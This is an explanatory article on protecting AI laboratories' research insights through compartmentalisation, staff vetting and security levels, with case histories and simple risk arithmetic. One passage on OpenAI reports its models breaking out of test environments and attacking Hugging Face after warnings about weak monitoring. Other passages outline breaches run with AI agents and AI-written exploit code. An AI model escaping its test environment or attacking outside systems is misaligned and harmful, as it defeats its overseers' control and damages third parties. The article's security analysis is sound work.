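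The summary resembles the declassified version of a secret file, and its safety depends on its author's skill. No login system can check whether the text gives away too much. For example, if the summary mentions that the recipe works badly without a certain kind of data, an expert reader may be able to guess part of the method.

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own system for managing them. An attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two ALPINE members must approve Dr Chen's request, and her copy of the summary contains a unique hidden marker so that the company can trace a leak to it. The operating system also tracks any document she writes using the summary and applies the same export restrictions to it. This is a modern form of the mandatory access control that Bell and LaPadula described, and it has the same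 gap, because the system cannot label what Dr Chen remembers.

Separate keys also don't keep a compartment's contents from its own members, who need to read them to work. If a foreign intelligence service plants an employee in ALPINE, that person can still learn the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that the spy's access would be limited to that compartment.

Under ISL5, the teams work in separate, shielded buildings. Nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone who transfers may have to wait out a cooling-off period. Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so she sends her request through administrators who are allowed to know that ALPINE exists but not to see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a removable drive to a handover point. Staff wipe the drive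 afterwards. The compartments also use equipment from different suppliers, so that one tampered product does not expose them all. An attacker therefore needs a separate operation against each compartment.

The two highest levels also include security-cleared staff and limits on travel, remote work and daily life. The experts disagreed about soundproofing and shielding against electronic emissions. Several with conventional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that these physical measures were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against a state.

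Dr Chen gets her answer at every level from ISL2 up without receiving the recipe. Her case is a favourable one for compartments, though, because she knows exactly which fact she needs and that another team has it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that confining people to a single compartment is especially hard in AI research, because they often need to combine ideas from several areas.

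### What division does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how much compartments could help. Suppose that each employee has the same yearly chance *p* of being compromised, whether by a hacker, a bribe or their own carelessness, and that these events are independent. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one of *n* people in a year is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In a company where 1,000 people can see everything and *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of losing everything is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the company instead divides its insights among ten compartments of 50 people each, with no overlap, the chance of losing any particular compartment is about 5 per cent, and the chance of losing at least one is about 39 per cent.

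Nobody has measured *p* for AI companies, so the figure of 0.1 per cent is only an assumption. The results change a great deal if it is wrong:

| Yearly chance per person | Open company: everything lost | Ten compartments: a particular one lost | Ten compartments: at least one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 39% | 99% |

The improvement comes partly from restricting access and partly from dividing the insights. The ten compartments have only 500 members in total, so half the company no longer has any access. If those 500 people could all see everything, the chance of a leak would still fall from 63 to 39 per cent, but every leak would expose all the insights. If the company instead put all 1,000 employees into ten compartments of 100, the chance of losing at least one compartment's insights would still be 63 per cent,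 but the typical loss would be a tenth of the total.

The calculation assumes that the compartments are independent, but in a real company many things connect them. Its estimate of the chance of losing all ten in the same year, about 1 in 13 trillion, is therefore not credible.

Administrators are the most obvious connection between compartments. Suppose 20 of them can reach the systems of all ten compartments. Even if each is no more likely to be compromised than anyone else, the chance of losing everything rises to about 2 per cent. Attackers have good reason to target them, and if that raises the chance of compromise to 1 per cent for each administrator, the chance of losing everything rises to 18 per cent. The company could remove this connection by giving each compartment its own administrators, but it would need more of them.

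Shared tools can do even more damage. Engineers use code search to find examples and trace faults across a company's software. If all 500 compartment members can search all the code, the chance of losing the code from every compartment in a year is back to 39 per cent, regardless of who is on the lists of authorised people. An internal AI assistant with access to every repository has the same effect.

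People also keep what they know when they change teams, even if the company cancels their access the day they leave. Suppose ten of a compartment's 50 members transfer to another team each year and are replaced. After three years, if they have all stayed with the company, 30 former members still know some of the compartment's contents. The number of people who could give those contents away has grown from 50 to 80, and the yearly chance of a loss from about 5 to nearly 8 per cent. A former member who now works in another compartment could give away parts of both. Former members who join a rival add to the risk in the same way, and the company can no longer monitor them.

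Finally, the formula covers only risks that arise person by person. A flaw in the login system can expose many accounts at once, and shortening access lists does not make such a flaw less likely. Compartments at ISL3 are vulnerable to this because they normally rely on the same login system. The separate keys at ISL4 add a further barrier, unless the attacker has taken over an account with permission to use them.

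### How far companies divide their work

Until recently, most staff at the leading laboratories could see much of the research discussion. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the technical details of the company's models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the forum held no customer data, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which summarises a New York Times report. NDTV reported that the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said in its defence that the hacker had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company, which means that information open to every employee included technical details worth stealing.

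By July 2025, OpenAI had introduced what it called "information tenting". Only staff who had been formally read in to a project could see its material or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The company developed sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments. These projects included o1, codenamed Strawberry, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Approved staff could discuss o1 only in certain parts of the office, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, and systems could not connect to the internet without specific permission.

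These measures closely resemble defence practice, including its vocabulary. The restriction on conversation is especially relevant to protecting insights, since controls on files would not stop two employees from discussing o1 in the canteen. RAND places access lists at ISL3 and offline systems at ISL4, but its levels are cumulative, so a few strict measures on selected projects do not place the whole company at either level. City AM also reported that tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI said that it was investing heavily in security and was not responding to any specific breach.

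The Reuters story from November 2026 suggests that much remained outside the tents. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it quickly. The sources said OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, though the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

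OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all of its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models. Both accounts can be true, because a company can guard a few projects closely while leaving much useful engineering knowledge open to most of its technical staff. Neither account gives the number of people who can read the shared repository, so outsiders cannot estimate the exposure.

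Outsiders reached that repository in July 2026. Hacktron AI, a security company, was looking for flaws under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report them. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* sets out how its researchers got in:

1. They uploaded a malicious image as a profile picture on OpenAI's public discussion forum. The forum's software processed it with an outdated component, which let them run their own code on the server.
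2. The forum shared a login system with other OpenAI services. A flaw in that system let the researchers impersonate OpenAI employees and enter their accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool.
3. An employee's account had a connection to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. The researchers used it to submit a harmless proposed change as proof that they had been there.

Hacktron's researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write the code that broke into the forum server, after an earlier version of Claude had failed. Hacktron said it took less than 72 hours to get from finding the flaw to reaching the repository, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). The researchers said they then stopped and did not study or download the source code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500.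 It later thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

The forum held nothing secret, but it mattered because it shared a login system with accounts that could reach the code. The calculation above leaves out this kind of connection. An attacker with worse intentions could have used it to read whatever the hijacked account could read. Stricter need-to-know rules would have given that account access to less.

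Other researchers, by contrast, said that OpenAI initially disregarded them. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that these independent researchers had found flaws that exposed employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed the company's code.

Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, gained access to internal Anthropic data in October. It spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's systems directly and failed. It then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack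 messages. Cathedral said that employees discussed Anthropic's most advanced models in those messages, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could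 have managed its outside software suppliers better.

Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the incident, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic says its controls on weights and code held. The contents of the Slack messages and meeting transcripts matter more for research insights, but neither company has published them. In September, a departing Anthropic developer had criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary office chat services, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*.

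OpenAI has since hired Cathedral to test its defences. In a 3 November post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, it also said it would more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws and pay up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. One of Reuters' sources said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure in August. OpenAI has not said whether that work includes splitting up the shared repository.

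## What secrecy costs research

Compartmentalisation protects information from theft by withholding it from most of a company's own researchers, including some who could have used it. Nobody has measured how much this slows research. People who debate the question usually cite historical cases, especially the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### The Manhattan Project

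General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, wanted each member to understand his own part of the work "and nothing more". Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025) quotes the phrase from his memoir. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves let nobody travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

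The scientists objected, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, insisted that they could not solve hard problems without weekly colloquia. Senior scientists there wore white badges, which admitted them to his lectures on the project's progress and unsolved problems. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges and learned only what their jobs required, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes. Groves tolerated the openness because it was confined to the laboratory site.

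There is a good argument that the openness helped. In 1944 the laboratory discovered that its planned design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and within weeks Oppenheimer reorganised most of the staff around a different one. Physicists who already understood the whole weapon could switch problems quickly. But how much the colloquia contributed is a guess, because we can't compare Los Alamos with the same project run without them.

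The openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team who was spying for the Soviet Union. He could attend the colloquia, and in 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Their first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Strict compartments would have reduced what Fuchs knew, but perhaps not by much, since he worked on the central calculations. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who also spied for the Soviets, could supply only rough sketches related to his workshop's jobs. Compartments aim to limit a spy like Fuchs to the kind of information Greenglass could provide, although much of the difference between the two men was expertise.

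Secrecy also created a safety risk at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium. Workers there moved and stored uranium dissolved in water without knowing what it was for. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms, so an amount that is safe when dry can start a chain reaction in solution. The physicist Richard Feynman came from Los Alamos to deal with the danger, but the army at first did not want him to explain it to the staff. According to Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, he replied that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety, and the army gave him permission.

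Dr Chen, in the example, knew which fact she needed and which team had it, whereas the Oak Ridge workers did not know there was anything to ask. Someone who understood both the physics and the plant had to notice the problem for them, and compartments reduce the number of such people. An AI company could make the same mistake if the engineers who run an unreleased model do not know what its testers have found it can do.

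Security rules can hinder people without protecting much. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that censors returned a letter in which he had described a curious repeating decimal, because it might have been a code. Meanwhile, the laboratory kept its work on the bomb in wooden filing cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and anyone could tip a cabinet back and pull the papers out through a gap underneath.

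Advocates of compartmentalisation and of open discussion can both cite the Manhattan Project's success. Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists designed and made the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years. Most of the project was strictly compartmentalised, but a small group at its centre discussed the work freely among themselves, so the result cannot show which arrangement deserves the credit. The project also had a single goal, enormous funding and a war to keep people at their posts, whereas a frontier AI laboratory's competitors would readily hire staff who dislike its rules.

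### The swing towards sharing, and back

American intelligence agencies had a similar argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA had learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not ask for either man to be put on a watchlist until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, reported in 2004 that the agencies divided information too finely and that their staff risked punishment for sharing it but gained little. It also pointed out that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. This objection is even stronger in research, where nobody knows in advance which two ideas will fit together.

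The agencies began to share information more widely. The State Department, for example, made many of its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, a Defense Department network for information classified up to Secret. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand military reports from the network and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. By volume, the WikiLeaks disclosures and Snowden's are the largest leaks of classified material, according to *The Declassification Engine*. The State Department took its cable database off the network later that year, and the president issued an order on insider threats in 2011.

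Manning's job required reports about Iraq, but she could download cables from embassies worldwide. The commission had recommended shared networks that controlled access to each piece of data, but SIPRNet had few such controls. A limit on bulk copying would have prevented most of the loss while still letting analysts read widely. An AI company could adopt the same compromise for its code.

### What the strictest levels ask of staff

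The burden on researchers rises sharply between RAND's middle and upper insight security levels (ISLs). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL1 and ISL2 add little burden to daily work. ISL3 is a noticeable constraint, though defence contractors and other regulated businesses already follow similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 affect employees' private lives.

| | ISL4 | ISL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Approval before international trips, with tighter rules for risky destinations | Complete bans for some roles or destinations |
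| Place of work | A few approved, fixed office locations | No remote work; secure company premises only |
| Home | No requirement | Possibly on site or next to it |
| Relationships | Disclosure of any that could create a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion | No further rule |
| Conversation | Soundproofed rooms for the most sensitive subjects | No discussion outside approved areas, even in private |
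| Publishing | Company review of papers, blog posts and social media | No further rule |
| Working day | No personal devices in secure areas, searches on leaving, compulsory holidays and job rotation | No exceptions to the rules, even when systems are down |

The compulsory holidays are a security measure, because a colleague who covers for someone may notice misuse that the person was hiding. ISL5 would also restrict access to people within one country's clearance system, which would exclude much of the current workforce.

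The young scientists at Los Alamos made comparable sacrifices. According to Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992), they agreed to live behind barbed wire for years and to go home only in dire emergencies. They accepted this for the length of a war, whereas an AI company would have to ask its staff to accept it indefinitely.

Even some advocates of SL5, the highest security level, think that AI companies cannot copy the defence security system in full. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within three years. But in *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, that clearances take too long, and that frontier engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. She wants new methods to compensate for leaving out these measures.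 The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also calls for rules that are "productivity-optimised" and specific to AI data centres.

Secrecy also limits safety research that depends on outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic excluded model architectures because it considered them especially likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Researchers who worry that a new architecture will make models harder to supervise therefore cannot ask METR to examine it.

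The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted argued most about measures like these. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They differed on whether the protection was worth the disruption in a particular organisation, which depends largely on how valuable the secrets are and how long they last.

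### How long a secret is worth keeping

A secret loses its value as the rest of the field catches up. Suppose that general progress halves the computing power needed for a given result every *T* months, and that a secret technique cuts it by a factor of *f*. The secret is then worth about this many months of general progress:

*T* × log₂ *f*

If *T* is eight months, a technique that halves the computing power needed is worth eight months. That estimate is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, with a published margin of error of about five to 14 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give a rate of roughly threefold a year, citing work from November 2025. This is equivalent to a halving every seven and a half months, so the newer figure changes little.

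Rivals also buy more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Algorithms also improve threefold a year, which brings the combined gain to about fifteenfold. At that rate, a technique that halves the computing power needed for training is worth only about three months of progress.

| What the secret does | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months | Rival also adds chips fivefold a year |
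|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 20% of the computing power | 1.6 months | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 1 month |
| Saves half | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months | 3 months |
| Saves 90% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months | 10 months |

A rival that cannot buy more chips, for example because of American export controls, gains more from stealing the same techniques, since it has no other way to make up the difference. Chinese laboratories therefore have a stronger motive to steal them than an American competitor with plenty of hardware.

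Secure buildings and vetting take much longer than eight months to set up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say ISL5's isolated facilities can take years to complete, and a summary of the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 might need five years of research and development. By then most of today's secrets will be public or obsolete.

Defence scientists raised a similar objection in 1970. Seitz and a Defense Department task force that included the physicist Edward Teller concluded that the government could profitably cut its classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent, and that such information should, with few exceptions, stay secret for no more than five years. The task force even thought that complete openness might gain the country more than it lost, though it considered this impractical at the time, according to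 FAS's *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*. Its members were experienced, and some were veterans of the bomb programme, but they did not base these judgements on a measured comparison.

The reply is that a building protects every secret the company will have while the building stands. A facility that takes three years to build and lasts ten would cover 15 successive eight-month periods. If a laboratory finds several techniques a year and rivals rediscover each one eight months later, the laboratory keeps its lead because new techniques replace those that have spread. A thief who takes all its current secrets removes that lead at once, and a planted employee who keeps passing on new ones prevents it from returning.

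I find no way around one weakness in this reply, which is that a facility cannot protect anything until it opens.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies that might need the upper levels to start early on buildings, vetting and supplier checks, which keeps the option open even if they never use it.

### Speed against security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. The argument is that leads are short, so if a company slows down to protect its methods, they may soon be outdated, and rivals, including Chinese ones, would take its customers and best staff. Supporters of light regulation add that companies already have good commercial reasons to guard their work.

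Their opponents answer that a laboratory loses its lead anyway if its work is stolen. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that fear of China catching up was no reason to neglect security, because thieves were already taking American work "on a routine basis". NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reported that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, said on a podcast that he was 90 per cent sure Chinese spies were inside them. Neither man published evidence that would let outsiders check how much spies have taken. Arnold, who has also written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that laboratories should count as strategic national assets and that disclosure rules alone will not protect them.

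A rough calculation shows what the two sides need to settle. Suppose that security rules slow a laboratory's progress by a fraction *s*, that a serious theft would cost it *L* months of its lead, and that the rules reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by *r*. The rules preserve more of the lead than they cost if:

*r* × *L* > 12 × *s*

If the rules slow research by 10 per cent, the laboratory loses 1.2 months a year. If a theft would erase eight months of its lead, the rules are worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points. A 25 per cent slowdown raises that threshold to 37.5 points. But if a theft would erase a two-year lead, the threshold for a 10 per cent slowdown is only five points. All these inputs are assumptions, and the calculation counts only the laboratory's lead, not the harm a thief could do to other people with a dangerous model.

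A rival may also catch up without stealing anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The budget comparison needs care because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its final training run excluded earlier research, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Still, to the extent that DeepSeek relied on its own discoveries, tighter American security would not have stopped it.

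Thiergart thinks security matters even if China catches up, because an attacker can sabotage a model or its training data as well as steal it. She argues that if AI systems come to do most AI research, a laboratory that loses weeks or months to sabotage might never recover its position. Even a laboratory with no secrets to protect would therefore have reason to control who can change its systems.

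### What the laboratories chose

For years OpenAI mostly chose speed over security, according to people who worked there. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner titled an internal memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Researchers also modified the isolated environments where they tested new models, and the company did not always check those changes for security flaws. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

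Frenkel and colleagues report that two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no extra protections followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

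OpenAI then moved people as well as money. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, ordered the August 2026 transfer of production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters' sources. The company also uses AI to check code, sort almost all initial security alerts and look for excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Such automation could make security cheaper without slowing researchers. It does less to reduce the harm that compartments do to research by keeping information from researchers.

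Anthropic has published a roadmap of its security goals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits the company for this, but says the roadmap also shows how far Anthropic is from where it wants to be in about a year. The essay recommends that laboratories begin with their riskiest internal models and ask staff what they could accept, since plans that ignore the burden on employees tend to fail.

Outsiders' estimates suggest gradual improvement:

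| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gladstone AI, in The Washington Times | No level given; poor practice at some leading laboratories, such as working on laptops in cafés |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; perhaps a few with some SL4 measures; some much lower |
| 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Broadly SL3, with some SL4 measures |

All three are informal judgements, and Thiergart said that no company states its level publicly. The 2026 estimate is also open to some doubt. An SL3 system should be able to stop a criminal syndicate, but that summer Hacktron's three researchers reached OpenAI's private code. They did not reach any weights, so a company may well protect its weights at about SL3 while its code and research discussions remain easier to steal.

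## Vetting the people who get access

Compartmentalisation can't protect information from the people who are allowed to see it, so agencies investigate people before giving them access. An AI laboratory can get some of its staff cleared by the government, but only for classified work and after a wait of months. Otherwise it has to vet them itself, with much weaker powers.

### How an American clearance works

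If a laboratory wins a contract to adapt a model for missile defence, an engineer who needs Top Secret data cannot apply for her own clearance, and the laboratory cannot nominate itself. The National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a government body or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that a specific contract requires classified access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the company, including its parent companies and private equity backers, for foreign ownership or influence. DCSA makes 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

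Once the company qualifies, the engineer fills in Standard Form 86, which is more than 100 pages long. It covers ten years of addresses and jobs, along with foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Lying on it is a federal crime. A simpler form is being introduced, but DCSA had collected only a few hundred copies by mid-2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting.

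Investigators check applicants' answers against police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview applicants and people who know them.

An adjudicator then decides whether she is eligible, using 13 published guidelines known as SEAD-4. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, past handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Each guideline lists circumstances that raise a concern and others that ease it. A large unpaid debt counts against her, for example, but less so if she fell ill, lost her job and is now repaying it. The adjudicator weighs her whole record and resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

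A DCSA official gave an industry advisory committee the latest average times for contractors' staff, which ClearanceJobs reported:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, while the government's end-to-end targets are 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret. Better algorithms have tended to halve the computing power a language model needs in roughly eight months.

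All these figures call for some caution. Until this year officials reported only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. For Top Secret investigations, the council's report gives 67 days by that method and 82 days for all cases, while the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days. GAO, Congress's auditor, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

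The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers undergoing federal vetting can start work before it ends, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and the most informative records. Only about half of agencies supplied data for this estimate. A laboratory could similarly give new staff harmless work while it checks them.

After she is cleared, the engineer enters continuous vetting, which runs automated checks of records for as long as she holds a trusted post. Under the old system, investigators might not have looked at her again for five years. DCSA stopped offering those periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now has roughly 984,000 contractor enrolments in continuous vetting. But someone has to investigate the alerts it produces, and the number waiting rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. Contractors complained that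 an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and that there is no deadline for resolving it.

### The spies who passed

Most of the best-known American spies passed their vetting and turned years later. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study by Katherine Herbig for the Defense Department, examined 173 Americans who had spied or tried to since 1947. Of those who began after 1990, 37 per cent had no clearance, and the rest had passed the government's checks. Two thirds had volunteered, and 80 per cent received no money. Divided loyalty had become a more common motive than in earlier decades. The previous edition, by Herbig and Martin Wiskoff in 2002, found that about a quarter of the spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began, which vetting done years earlier could not have detected.

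These studies cover only people who were identified, and the most skilful spies may differ from them. They also can't show how many spies vetting kept out, because an agency never learns what a rejected applicant would have done.

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than two decades and was in debt after a divorce when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered to sell secrets. He betrayed most of the CIA's important Soviet sources, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten people he had named. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000, and a colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989. The CIA was slow to investigate, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

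Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and offered to spy for Soviet military intelligence three years later. He spied on and off until his arrest in 2001. In 25 years the FBI never gave him a polygraph test or made him file a detailed financial disclosure. Today's automated checks might well have flagged Ames's spending, but they would have had less to detect in Hanssen's case because he lived more modestly.

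Vetting on entry could have found little about either man, but Ana Montes had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She still got her clearance, passed a polygraph in 1994 and became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba before the FBI caught her in 2001. A foreign service that wanted to plant a researcher in an AI laboratory would look for someone like her, with a clean record and a talent for the work.

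### Why rare spies are hard to screen for

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the thing it tests for is rare. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, gave an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Energy Department requested the study after it began giving polygraph tests to scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

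A polygraph records breathing, heart activity and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. An index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen spy has a 90 per cent chance of looking more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent employee. The council thought real security screening would be less accurate.

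The examiner has to choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. A low threshold catches more spies but fails more innocent people:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

The chance that someone who fails screening is a spy depends on three numbers: the share of staff who are spies (*b*), the share of spies who fail (*s*) and the share of innocent staff who fail (*f*).

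chance = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If one in every 1,000 people tested is a spy, and the lower threshold fails 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of everyone else, then about one in every 200 people who fail is a spy, or 0.5 per cent. At the higher threshold, the chance that someone who fails is a spy rises to 5 per cent, but eight in ten spies pass, and their managers may then trust them more than before.

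The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It works better in investigating a specific incident, where the examiner can ask about details that only the culprit would know. Supporters of screening reply that the prospect of a test deters some people and leads others to confess. The council accepted that this was possible, and it could happen even if the polygraph couldn't detect lies, as long as people believed it could.

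The same arithmetic applies to a credit check, a personality questionnaire or software that scores employees for risk. Someone who fails is more likely to be a spy if the employer tests a group in which spies are more common. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people with access to its weights and one is a spy. At the lower threshold, someone who fails has about a 5 per cent chance of being the spy, and the laboratory has to investigate around 16 innocent people. A failed check therefore justifies a closer look at someone, but is a poor reason to dismiss them.

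### What a private employer may do

An American laboratory can interview applicants, call their referees and hire a firm to search public records. It has no access to intelligence files, and several laws limit the checks it can make.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a chance to challenge mistakes. The act lets government agencies, but not private employers, withhold some of these notices in national security investigations. In California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also requires employers to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and gives the applicant a right to the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign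 AI Talent* quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons objected before a Senate committee that companies could not share a counter-intelligence assessment with the candidate it concerned. Doing so would show a planted applicant what had given them away.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test. An employer may ask for one while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if it reasonably suspects an employee who had access, but it cannot dismiss someone merely for refusing. The government is exempt, and some agencies may also test their contractors' staff. Given the council's findings, a laboratory probably loses little protection by not using lie detector tests.

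Discrimination law has a larger effect on how a laboratory can decide who gets access to what. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. An immigration law also forbids most employers to favour citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents when hiring. It does not protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, but a laboratory that turned away Chinese visa holders while accepting Canadian ones would still risk a national-origin claim. A company may insist on citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, but its own security policy is not enough.

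Under the "deemed export" rule, by contrast, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and may need a licence. Companies can misjudge how export rules and anti-discrimination law fit together. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly used export rules as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied this, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

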